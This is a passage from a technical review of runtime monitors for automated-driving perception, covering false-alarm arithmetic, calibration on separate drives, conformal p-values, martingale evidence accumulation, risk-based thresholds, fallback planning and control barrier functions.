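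Bergler and colleagues conclude that larger distances are associated with lower accuracy. Their clearest example is movable barriers, which vary a lot in appearance. The classifier got only 76% of them right, compared with an average of 91%, and their distances were unusually large. But with only 23 classes, one such outlier can produce much of a correlation. In one sentence of their discussion, they also appear to state the opposite, that distances are larger for classes the classifier recognises better.

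The test images were a random half of the public validation set, so the experiment compared easy classes with hard ones and did not include a deliberate change in conditions, such as from clear weather to fog. SafeML also needs a batch of images before it can compute a distance. Bergler and colleagues found it too slow for real-time use and left the choice of an alarm threshold for later work.

### Why most alarms can be false

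A score that predicts errors can still produce mostly false alarms, because errors are rare. Suppose a car records 10,000 frames, about 17 minutes at ten frames a second, and the detector misses an object in 2% of them. If the monitor raises an alarm on 60% of the frames with a miss and 5% of the rest, it produces 120 correct alarms and 490 false ones.

| | Missed object | No missed object | Total |
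|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| No alarm | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detector missed an object in only 120 of the 610 frames that raised an alarm, or 20%. The score still helps predict mistakes, because this rate is ten times the 2% average, and the rate in frames without an alarm is 0.9%. But a car that braked at every alarm would brake unnecessarily four times out of five.

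If *p* is the share of frames with a missed object, *r* the share of those that trigger an alarm, and *f* the share of the other frames that do, then

*useful share of alarms = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))*

With the same monitor, the share of useful alarms falls to 6% if the detector misses an object in only 0.5% of frames, and rises to 75% if it misses an object in 20% of frames. For half of the alarms to be useful when the detector misses an object in 2% of frames, as in the original example, the monitor could flag only about 1.2% of the frames without a missed object, instead of 5%.

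Alarms can still be unreliable in fog, even though the detector misses more there, because fog also raises the score on frames that the detector handles correctly, which pushes *f* above 5%. If the detector misses an object in 20% of foggy frames, and the monitor flags 80% of those frames and half of the others, only 29% of the alarms are for frames with a missed object.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. Most tests count it as an error when the detector misses a distant parked car for one frame, but such a miss rarely endangers anyone. Tests that count every miss record far more errors, and make alarms look useful far more often, than tests that count only dangerous misses.

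### Safety gained and availability lost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed the three measures introduced earlier (safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost), partly to make such choices explicit. Engineers first define which outcomes are dangerous and what the system loses when it stops. They then use the measures to compare the system with and without its monitor.

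A small test on CIFAR-10, with brightness altered in half the images, compared a monitor built on the classifier's own features with one built on those of a separate autoencoder. The reported figures imply that the first caught 23% of the classifier's errors and also rejected 23% of its correct answers, which is no better than rejecting images at random. The second caught 57% of the errors and rejected 45% of the correct answers. The classifier's own features were no help in predicting its errors here, although they had seemed the natural choice. The classifier was small and got only 79% of ordinary test images right, so a modern detector's features may well do better.

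A driving test by Guerin and colleagues shows how much the definition of danger matters. They ran 53 simulations in CARLA with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. In the test, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency brake relies on a YOLOv5 detector to stop the car. A monitor triggers the brake if the image has too little contrast or if boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They scored this same monitor in two ways.

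| What counts as danger | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detection error in a frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches about three quarters of the frames with detection errors and wrongly rejects only 6.5% of all frames. However, it prevents only half of the collisions and reduces driving time by 80%. So much driving time is lost because braking ended the simulation, which meant that a single false alarm early in a 220-frame run eliminated all the frames after it. A car that slowed down instead of stopping would lose less driving time.

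Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used the same measures with real images from BDD100K and another YOLOv5 detector. Their monitors predict errors from weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. They trained several standard classifiers and their own monitor, which learns readable fuzzy rules, and used a random monitor as the baseline.

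When any missed object counted as an error, the detector failed on more than a third of the frames. Most of the trained monitors were close to chance. One standard method, naive Bayes, caught 39% of the frames with errors and flagged 40% of the others. (Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but in the published figures the total varies from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences mean little.)

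Salvi and colleagues then counted only dangerous misses, in which the detector failed to find a stopped car ahead. These occurred in about 0.5% of the frames. The first column of figures below was calculated from their values for safety gain and residual hazard.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
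| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses, but only by rejecting three quarters of all frames. The fuzzy monitor rarely intervened and caught none of them. Salvi and colleagues point out that they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was least reliable, so a monitor had less room to improve the results. The test also included only about a dozen dangerous misses, so the percentages are rough.

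Like these monitors, a whole-frame disparity score responds to darkness, blur and weather, so it may have the same difficulty predicting whether the detector will miss a particular car. Scores for small regions are more likely to predict such a miss, because they describe the part of the image where the error occurs.

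## Choosing the alarm threshold

Even if a score predicts the detector's mistakes, a monitor needs a threshold to decide when to raise an alarm. Engineers usually set it at a percentile. Sun and colleagues, for example, used a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. This is convenient for comparing methods in a laboratory, but a camera running at 30 frames a second would produce 5,400 falsely flagged frames an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require a threshold that accepts all but one in 108,000 familiar frames, and engineers would need several times that many frames to estimate it.

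A percentage of frames also doesn't show how many separate alarms a driver would notice. The 5,400 frames could be 54 alarms of 100 frames, each caused by one odd shop front, or thousands of alarms lasting only a frame or two.

Scoring regions separately makes false alarms more frequent. If each of 50 regions has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of frames will contain at least one. Engineers should therefore set the threshold from the highest regional score in each frame, because the monitor compares that score with the threshold.

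### Calibration images from separate drives

To choose the threshold, engineers need distance scores for familiar images held out of the training data, usually called a calibration set. A training image is already in the reference set, so its nearest neighbour is itself and its distance is zero. Excluding the image itself hardly helps, because the previous video frame is almost a copy.

If the images used to set the threshold are picked at random from all the recorded frames, many will have near copies in the reference set. Suppose that neighbouring frames lie about 0.05 apart, while frames from a new drive typically lie 0.30 from the reference set. A random split might then give a threshold of 0.10, and the monitor would flag nearly every frame of its first real drive. A laboratory test that used the same random split would not reveal the problem, because its test frames would also have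 near copies in the reference set.

Engineers call this kind of overlap data leakage. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at a car manufacturer and found that most knew about it but understood it differently depending on their job. Removing exact duplicates is not enough to prevent leakage, since *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) found signs of it in a split of the KITTI driving images that had no duplicates.

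The safer rule is to assign whole drives to either the reference set or the calibration set. Even then, drives in the two sets may pass the same houses. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found a large geographical overlap between the training and test drives of nuScenes. Whether the overlap matters depends on the vehicle. If a shuttle runs on a fixed route, that route should count as familiar, so new drives along it are suitable for calibration. A private car needs calibration drives on roads that the reference set doesn't contain.

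If the descriptors come from the detector's backbone, the backbone should also be trained without the calibration drives, since a network may produce different features for images it was trained on. Engineers also have to finish the scoring method before calibrating, because they must apply the same scoring rule to the calibration data and the new data (*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, 2026). If they later change the number of neighbours or shrink the reference set, they have to calibrate again.

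### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses how unusual a new score is compared with the calibration scores. For a new score *s* and *n* calibration scores, it is

*p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1)*

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) used this formula to detect unfamiliar driving video and raised an alarm whenever *p* fell below a chosen level. For example, nine calibration scores might be 0.26, 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.45.

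| New score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 0.36 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 |

With *n* calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), or 0.1 for nine scores, however strange the new frame is. An alarm level of 5% therefore needs at least 19 calibration scores, and a level of one false alarm in 108,000 frames needs at least 107,999.

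The guarantee is that a familiar frame has a p-value of *α* or less with probability at most *α*. It requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. In the example, each of the ten scores then has a one-in-ten chance of being the highest. The guarantee holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the score. Even a monitor that assigned random numbers to frames would satisfy it, because the guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any dogs.

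The guarantee is also an average over all possible calibration sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how the actual false-alarm rate varies from one set to another. With 100 independent calibration scores and a target of 10%, the actual rate exceeds 15% for about 5% of calibration sets. With 1,600 scores and a target of 1%, it exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of sets. A manufacturer that calibrates once and ships the result to a whole fleet could therefore exceed its target across the fleet, so it should set the target somewhat below the rate it can tolerate.

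### Why video breaks the guarantee

Video frames are not exchangeable, because a frame with a high score usually follows another frame with a high score. A false-alarm rate that averages 1% over many drives may be zero on most of them and 40% on a few. Repeated frames also add little information to the calibration set. Ten drives with 10,000 frames each give 100,000 scores, but they may contain only ten combinations of weather, road and light.

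*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that a change in weather, lighting or sensor between calibration and deployment can also break the assumption. This is only sometimes a problem for a monitor. If the detector never learned from foggy images, fog should produce small p-values. But a change that the detector handles well, such as a slightly different camera, can push the false-alarm rate far above its target.

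One remedy is to calibrate the threshold on whole drives instead of single frames. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) did the equivalent for a two-armed robot. Its method smooths the score over each normal recording, keeps only the maximum, and sets the threshold from those maxima. For a car, engineers could use 99 calibration drives of similar length and set the threshold at the largest of the 99 maxima. A new drive in familiar conditions would then have at most a 1% chance of any false alarm, provided it is exchangeable with the calibration drives.

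This is a much more useful guarantee than a rate per frame, but a single strange reflection in one of the 99 drives could set the threshold for every car. Engineers should look at the frames that produced the highest maxima before accepting the threshold. They should not simply delete those drives, because similar reflections will occur on the road.

### Adding up evidence over frames

A monitor can also combine weak evidence from successive frames. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, did this with a martingale, which works like a running bet against the frames being familiar. The bet starts at 1, and each frame's p-value multiplies it by

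*b · pᵇ⁻¹*

where *b* is a number between 0 and 1. With *b* = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the bet by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.81 reduces it to 0.56 of its value. For familiar, independent frames the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet has no tendency to grow. Ten frames in a row with a p-value of 0.01 would raise it to almost 10 million. To avoid having to choose *b*, Cai and Koutsoukos averaged the result over all values from 0 to 1.

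They tried the martingale with two scores, neither of which uses nearest neighbours. The first uses an autoencoder to produce several slightly different reconstructions of each image, and measures the squared difference between the image and each reconstruction. The second uses a network trained to place all familiar images close to one point, and measures the squared distance to that point. The first score gives several p-values per frame, but the second gives only one, so its martingale uses the last 5, 10 or 20 frames.

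For the autoencoder, they added a cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running total *S* of the martingale's logarithm:

*new S = max(0, old S + log M − δ)*

Here *M* is the martingale and *δ* is an allowance subtracted at every frame. With *δ* = 6 and an alarm threshold of 156, *S* stays at zero while log *M* is 4. If log *M* jumps to 30 and stays there, *S* grows by 24 per frame and triggers the alarm after seven frames. A single strange frame triggers the alarm only if its log *M* is extremely large.

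Cai and Koutsoukos simulated emergency braking in CARLA at 20 frames a second. A car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away, and a neural network estimated the distance from camera images. They trained the network on 8,160 images with a rain setting of 0 to 20 out of 100, and used another 2,040 for calibration. The rain stayed within that range in 108 of the 200 test episodes and gradually rose above 20 in the other 92. In one of those 92, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The table shows some of the settings Cai and Koutsoukos reported.

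| Score | False alarms | Missed episodes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions per frame | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.7 frames (0.93 s) |
| Distance to centre, last 5 frames | 2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 15.1 frames (0.76 s) |
| Distance to centre, last 10 frames | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) |
| Distance to centre, last 20 frames | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) |

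The delay starts when the rain setting passes 20. A car at 90 km/h travels about 17 metres in 0.66 seconds. Part of this delay is unavoidable, because the rain setting rises by less than 7 points in the first 13 frames after passing 20.

Zero false alarms in 108 episodes is only weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could still be as high as 2.7% per episode, and since an episode lasts only about seven seconds, that would mean about 14 false alarms an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by searching for settings with a short delay, apparently on the same episodes.

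Their results also show that video frames are far from independent. At a slightly lower threshold, the 20-frame version raised one false alarm when log *M* exceeded 16. If frames were independent, fewer than one window in 8 million should exceed 16, and the familiar episodes contained only about 15,000 frames. The false alarm probably occurred because a reflection lasting ten frames counts as ten independent pieces of evidence. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that frames are correlated, and argue that those within a short window are roughly exchangeable with one another. But ten frames with the same reflection can be exchangeable with one another and still all differ from the calibration images. The martingale is a sensible way to accumulate evidence, but its threshold has to be set using data from whole drives rather than the theory.

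(Two smaller points concern the p-values themselves. Cai and Koutsoukos left out the "plus one", so a frame stranger than every calibration image gets a p-value of zero, which makes the martingale infinite. The p-values in a window also share one calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that this can raise a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to 20.5% in another test for combining p-values, but only when there are three times as many new scores as calibration scores. For 20 frames and 2,040 calibration images the effect is negligible.)

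Kaur and colleagues found that the autoencoder version did poorly when the camera froze and sent the same image repeatedly, because each image looked normal. Any monitor that scores frames one at a time has this weakness, including one based on nearest neighbours, but software can detect a frozen camera by checking whether successive frames are identical.

### Is nearest-neighbour search too slow?

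Cai and Koutsoukos rejected nearest-neighbour scores because they considered it infeasible to store the training set in a real vehicle. This objection is fair for storing every image or patch, but much weaker for a reduced reference set. The road-anomaly study *Far Away in the Deep Space* ran an exact search over 100,000 patch vectors on a graphics card of the same generation as Cai and Koutsoukos's. *CKNN* searched more than a million vectors with negligible delay for video at 25 frames a second, though only for the objects in each frame.

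The number of searches per frame matters as much as the size of the set. *VL-SAM-v3* (2026), an object detector that looks up similar examples in a memory bank, stores 10.83 million entries in 64 gigabytes and performs about 400 searches a second. At that speed, searching once for each of ten detected boxes would take 25 milliseconds, but searching once for each of 3,600 patches would take nine seconds.

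Faster methods exist for large sets. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tested their own method on up to 100 million vectors and found it 26 times faster than exhaustive search when it processed many queries together. They also tuned several ordinary approximate methods to find 99% of the true neighbours on average for familiar queries. But when queries were unlike the stored data, such as text used to search for images, between 51% and nearly 100% of searches found less than 99% of the true neighbours.

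Approximate search can miss some of a patch's nearest neighbours in the training data, which can only raise the patch's score. These misses won't hide an unfamiliar patch, but they also raise the scores of some familiar ones, so engineers should calibrate the threshold with the same approximate search that the car will use.

### Thresholds chosen by consequence

Engineers can choose the threshold that does the least harm, rather than one that gives a chosen false-alarm rate. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) defined risk as the probability of each failure multiplied by its severity, added over all failures. Failing to brake for a hazard had a severity of 3 because it can cause a head-on collision. Braking without a hazard had a severity of 1 because another car may hit the vehicle from behind.

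Suppose the detector reports nothing, but there is a hazard with probability *q*. Given these severities, the average harm is 3*q* if the car doesn't brake and 1 − *q* if it does, so the car should brake if *q* is above 1/4. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use the same reasoning to decide which of a detector's boxes to keep. If one missed object is as bad as *λ* false alarms, they keep every box whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + *λ*).

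Yuhas and Easwaran's system braked if the detector, a small version of YOLOv7, found a vehicle or pedestrian, or if an OOD monitor raised an alarm. The detector and monitor ran four times a second on a small embedded computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, and had to finish each run within 250 milliseconds. A larger input image makes either network more accurate but slower, and late results are useless. Yuhas and Easwaran therefore searched over combinations of image sizes, thresholds and monitor types. They used CARLA images with ten levels of artificial rain, and counted anything above 10% rain as unfamiliar because the detector's performance began to deteriorate there.

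| System | Risk | Detector's image width | Detector's confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, 4 frames a second | 0.634 | 192 pixels | 0.20 |
| Detector and monitor, 4 frames a second | 0.210 | 160 pixels | 0.14 |
| Detector and monitor, 3 frames a second | 0.274 | 384 pixels | 0.61 |

At four frames a second, adding the monitor reduced the risk by two thirds without using more computing time. (The paper gives the reduction as 42.3%, the difference between the two risk values.) Adding the monitor also changed the best detector settings, so tuning the detector and monitor separately would have missed this solution. No combination met the computing limits at five frames a second.

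The winning monitor used a single number from an autoencoder's compressed representation, the one that responded most to rain. Computing a full reconstruction took too long. Nearest-neighbour distance was not tested this way, and a 460-megabyte reference set would take up almost a quarter of that computer's memory.

The minimum-risk threshold depends on how often the car meets unfamiliar conditions. Eight of the ten rain levels counted as unfamiliar, which is far more rain than most cars see. In a made-up example, the detector misses a hazard in 30% of rainy frames and 2% of clear ones, and half of all frames contain no hazard. A sensitive monitor flags 90% of rainy frames and 10% of clear ones, while a cautious monitor flags 50% and 1%. With severities of 3 and 1, the risks are:

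| Share of rainy frames | No monitor | Cautious monitor | Sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 2% | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.113 |

The sensitive monitor is the best choice for a very wet test set but the worst on an ordinary road. Yuhas and Easwaran list this dependence on conditions among their limitations, along with their assumption that results on successive frames are independent. They also treat any visible vehicle or pedestrian as a reason to brake, which would keep a car in a city from moving at all. Their method is still a better starting point than a 95% rule, because it requires engineers to state how serious each kind of error is.

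### Using a threshold in another condition

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition still works in another. They used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, instead of camera images, and applied the threshold to the detector's uncertainty instead of distance to training data. Four copies of the detector each looked for cars. One uncertainty score measured how much their boxes disagreed, and the other measured the uncertainty in classifying the object as a car. The system rejected detections whose uncertainty was above the threshold, which was chosen so that, averaged over frames, at most a set share of the accepted detections were wrong.

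Patel and Jung then used each threshold unchanged at a different distance, in different weather, or on a different dataset with a separately trained detector. With a limit of 10% wrong detections, thresholds from near objects often failed on far ones, and thresholds from clear weather often failed in rain. Thresholds from far objects held on near ones, and thresholds from rain held in clear weather. With a limit of 1%, no threshold clearly failed after a change of weather, but those that met the limit in a new condition rejected at least 71% of the correct detections.

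The table shows three of the changes after which a threshold broke a limit. AUROC here measures how well the score separates wrong detections from correct ones.

| Change | AUROC before | AUROC after | Wrong detections before any rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.92 | 0.85 | Rose from 34% to 76% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.84 | 0.86 | Rose from 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.75 | 0.91 | Rose from 35% to 55% |

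In two of the three cases, AUROC rose even though the threshold failed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if they all shift by the same amount. If a replacement camera added 0.10 to every disparity score, AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold set just above the old scores for familiar frames would now flag almost every frame. The AUROC values reported for driving monitors therefore can't show whether one threshold will work everywhere.

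These failures are less certain than they look, because the analysis treats video frames as independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they had too few to show either success or failure at the 1% limit. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1% takes at least 299 independent recordings without an error, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 recordings. A manufacturer claiming fewer than one false alarm per 100 drives would likewise need a separate set of 299 drives without a false alarm for each condition in the claim.

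Camera detectors have a similar problem with their confidence thresholds. Taylor and colleagues chose a threshold on clear days so that YOLOv8 would miss at most 20% of objects, but it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for night brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image. Switching thresholds would also require the car to detect the current condition, and their attempts to recognise the weather from camera images did not reliably identify fog.

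A disparity monitor with a separate, higher threshold for night no longer warns about darkness, the same drawback as rescaling the distances. Engineers should use such a threshold only if tests have shown that the detector works at night.

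## How the vehicle uses the score

A vehicle can use the disparity score in three ways. It can start a fallback, such as stopping, when the score passes the alarm threshold. It can lower its speed or widen its safety margins gradually as the score rises. It can also save the images with the highest scores, so that engineers can label them and retrain the detector. These uses make very different demands on the score:

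| Use | Speed | Smoothness | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | A fraction of a second | Jumps matter only near the threshold | One threshold with a known false-alarm rate |
| Graded speed or margins | Every frame | No large jumps anywhere in the range | A conversion from every score to metres or km/h |
| Saving scenes | Minutes or hours | None needed | Only the ranking has to be right |

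### Starting a fallback

The alarm is either on or off, so small errors in the score usually do little harm. If the score stays close to the threshold, however, the fallback would start and stop repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, for example by starting the fallback at 0.60 and ending it only when the score drops below 0.50.

Finding a fallback that is itself safe is harder. An emergency stop is reasonable in a car park, but on a motorway the car behind may not stop in time. *Connected Dependability Cage* proposes switching from the neural networks to simpler software that groups lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. This software has no training set, so it can still report unfamiliar kinds of obstacle. However, the tests on the vehicle covered only the emergency stop, not the switch.

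*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete fallback system built around a nearest-neighbour alarm, mostly for a delivery drone. An object detector lists what the drone's camera shows, and a small language model turns this list into a vector. The monitor compares the vector with stored vectors from normal flights and raises an alarm if the five most similar are still too different. A larger language model then decides whether the unusual object is a hazard and, if so, where the drone should go instead.

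That decision takes time, and a fast vehicle may lose its safe options while it waits. The planner therefore computes a route to every recovery area and keeps the routes identical for the longest time the decision could take. The drone follows the shared part, usually slowing down, and can still take any of the routes once the decision is made. In 500 simulated scenarios with decisions limited to 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the chosen recovery area. A planner that kept a fallback ready but did not account for the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that started planning only after the danger was known succeeded in 15%.

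*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proves a related guarantee for a planner that recomputes a short plan at every step. If the planner has a feasible fallback at the start, the vehicle stays within its safety limits before and after the alarm. The guarantee depends on the alarm, so it does not cover an obstacle, such as a dog, that the monitor misses.

Computing the alarm was fast enough for a vehicle. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, an embedded computer took about 53 milliseconds to list the objects and compute the vector, and the comparison added negligible time. The larger model, GPT-3.5, took 3.1 seconds on average over a network connection, during which a car at 30 metres a second would travel 93 metres. A newer model might answer faster, but the planner would still need a firm upper limit on the delay.

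Sinha and colleagues also tested the alarm on driving scenes in CARLA, this time with one vector per camera image from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. The alarm caught 86% of the anomalies, with false alarms on 5% of the normal images, but the stored images came from the same routes as the test images. When they stored only images from other routes, false alarms rose to 57%, and a car that started a fallback that often would be useless. The same problem arises when the drives used for calibration overlap with the reference set.

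Vectors computed from lists of objects did not have this problem, because a new street with ordinary objects produces an ordinary list. The best version caught 95% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms. But it used the simulator's own object lists, and a real detector might miss the dog.

### Lowering the speed gradually

A graded response gives the car options between carrying on as normal and stopping. Suppose tests show that the detector reliably finds pedestrians up to 80 metres away when the score is 0.30, but only up to 40 metres away when it is 0.45. With half a second to react and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within 80 metres from 101 km/h and within 40 metres from 69 km/h. The car could therefore reduce its maximum speed from 101 to 69 km/h as the score rises from 0.30 to 0.45.

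Each increase of 0.01 then lowers the maximum speed by about 2 km/h, so a score that fluctuates by 0.03 between frames would keep changing the maximum speed by about 6 km/h. The conversion from score to speed also has to be correct at every score. In the Chalmers tests, detector performance at the same distance differed quite a lot between towns and types of noise, so one conversion may not be enough.

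### From distance to an error bound

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, showed how distance from the training data can give a limit on perception error. Their software estimates a vehicle's position from its camera image. The argument has four steps:

1. At each training position *x_d*, measure the error of the estimate.
2. Assume that, within a radius *r* of *x_d*, the error changes by at most *S* metres for every metre between the vehicle and *x_d*.
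3. At any position *x* within that radius, the error is then limited:

   *error(x) ≤ error(x_d) + S · ‖x − x_d‖*

4. Decide how large an error the controller can tolerate. The region of safe operation consists of all positions where this limit is no larger than the tolerable error for at least one training position.

For example, suppose the error at a training position is 0.1 metres and *S* is 0.2. Two metres away, the error is at most 0.5 metres. If the controller can tolerate 0.7 metres, the safe region extends 3 metres from that position, provided *r* is at least 3 metres.

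To estimate *S*, Dean and colleagues collect more images at closely spaced positions around each training position. For each new position, they divide the change in error by the distance from the training position, then use the largest result. The error might rise more steeply between the sampled positions, so they add a margin that shrinks as the spacing gets finer. The size of this margin depends on a further assumption about how smoothly the error varies.

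The controller needs its own condition, because an error in the estimated position can steer the vehicle away from the training positions, which can make the next error larger. Let *D* be how far the vehicle would stray from them with perfect measurements, *G* how many extra metres it strays per metre of error, and *R₀* the largest error at a training position. Combining the two effects gives

*error ≤ (S·D + R₀) / (1 − S·G)*

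(The printed theorem leaves out the *S* before *D*, but its proof implies that it belongs there.) With *S* = 0.2, *D* = 1 metre, *R₀* = 0.1 metres and *G* = 2, the error stays below 0.5 metres and the vehicle stays within 2 metres of the training positions. If *S·G* reaches 1, the formula gives no limit, because each error can cause another at least as large.

Dean and colleagues tested this in CARLA with two position estimators. One matched ORB features to about 200 reference images, and the other used a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. Controllers that met the condition kept the vehicle close to the training positions, while standard controllers let it drift away until the position estimate failed.

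### Why the argument is hard to defend for raw images

The distance in this argument is between vehicle positions, not between images or descriptors. Dean and colleagues assume that the position fully determines the image. If the vehicle returns to a training position in fog, the distance is still zero and the error limit is still 0.1 metres, however badly the software performs.

A disparity score would rise in fog, but engineers would then have to show that the detector's error grows at a limited rate as the distance between descriptors increases. Measuring that rate would take far too many images. Sampling ten points in each direction requires 100 images per training point for two position coordinates, but 10²⁰ for descriptors that vary in 20 independent directions.

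A detector's error can also jump abruptly. With the confidence threshold of 0.695 from the runway example, the detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.70 but misses one with 0.69. A tiny change in the image can turn a correct detection into a complete miss, so no finite *S* covers the jump. The assumption also fails if a dog and a piece of pavement have almost the same descriptor, because the error then differs greatly between two points that are very close together.

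In *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) extended the approach to vehicles with more realistic, nonlinear motion, including a simulated car that uses colour and depth images. Their error limit holds with high probability inside a "trusted domain" near the training data, and the planner keeps the vehicle inside it. But they define this domain by the vehicle's state and known facts such as obstacle locations, so it does not account for unexpected fog either.

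An error limit based on a disparity score is best treated as an empirical estimate. Engineers can measure how large the errors usually are at each score, but they can't derive a guarantee for conditions they have not tested.

### Control barrier functions and jumping margins

A control barrier function is a common way to turn an error limit into driving commands. It is a number *h* that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe set. The controller may choose only commands that satisfy

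*rate of change of h ≥ −α·h*

where *α* is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. Close to it, *h* may fall only slowly, and at the boundary not at all, so a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there. A safety filter based on this condition takes the planner's command and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the condition.

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van and *h* is the gap between them minus a safety margin. With *α* = 1 per second, the car may approach at no more than *h* metres per second. The margin is 0.5 metres plus 4 metres per unit of disparity score. If the score jumps from 0.2 to 0.5 in one frame, the margin widens from 1.3 to 2.5 metres.

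| Gap to the van | Permitted speed before the jump | Permitted speed after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8.7 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| 3.3 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.7 m/s | Must reverse at 0.5 m/s |

The permitted speed falls by 1.2 m/s in every row. At 30 frames a second, a car already at the limit would have to brake at 36 m/s² to comply within one frame, about four times what good brakes achieve on a dry road. In the last row, the car is outside its safe set without having moved, and if another car is waiting behind it, it has no permissible command.

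*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds a perception error limit to this condition. The controller must keep a larger safety margin when the limit is larger or the command is stronger. The paper also gives the largest error for which a command that meets the condition is guaranteed to exist.

Their guarantee requires the error limit to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the measurement can change the limit only slightly. Plain nearest-neighbour distance meets this requirement if the descriptor changes smoothly with the image. Kinks where the nearest reference descriptor changes are allowed, but jumps caused by vanishing keypoints or ratio scores are not. Even a smooth score can rise sharply between frames, for example when a passing lorry reveals a dog.

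Engineers often let the controller break the condition at a heavy penalty. The controller can then always find a command, but safety is no longer guaranteed. They could also limit how fast the margin grows. At 0.6 metres a second, the increase from 1.3 to 2.5 metres would take two seconds and need only gentle braking, but the margin would be too small in the meantime. A safer option is for the car to always keep enough distance to switch to the largest margin, much as the drone's planner keeps its recovery routes open. However, this makes the car slower even on familiar streets.

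*Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses a different source of abrupt commands, a barrier condition that switches on all at once. It phases the condition in gradually as the vehicle nears the boundary. Because the phasing depends on the distance to the boundary, it does not smooth a jump in the error limit.

Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. After learning from 800 images, the software estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a virtual camera. With a fixed error limit of 0.2, the filter kept the Segway within its safe range of tilt, while a standard filter did not.

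They also describe an error limit based on the number *N* of training examples within a radius *γ*:

*error ≤ L·γ + σ / √N*

where *L* and *σ* are constants. This resembles a nearest-neighbour score, although it again measures distance between vehicle states. Suppose *L·γ* is 0.1 metres and *σ* is 0.4 metres. With 100 nearby examples the limit is 0.14 metres, and with one it is 0.5 metres. If that last example falls just outside the radius, the limit becomes infinite. Dean and colleagues use the formula to decide where to collect training data, which suits it better than setting a margin on the road.

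### ATOM-CBF

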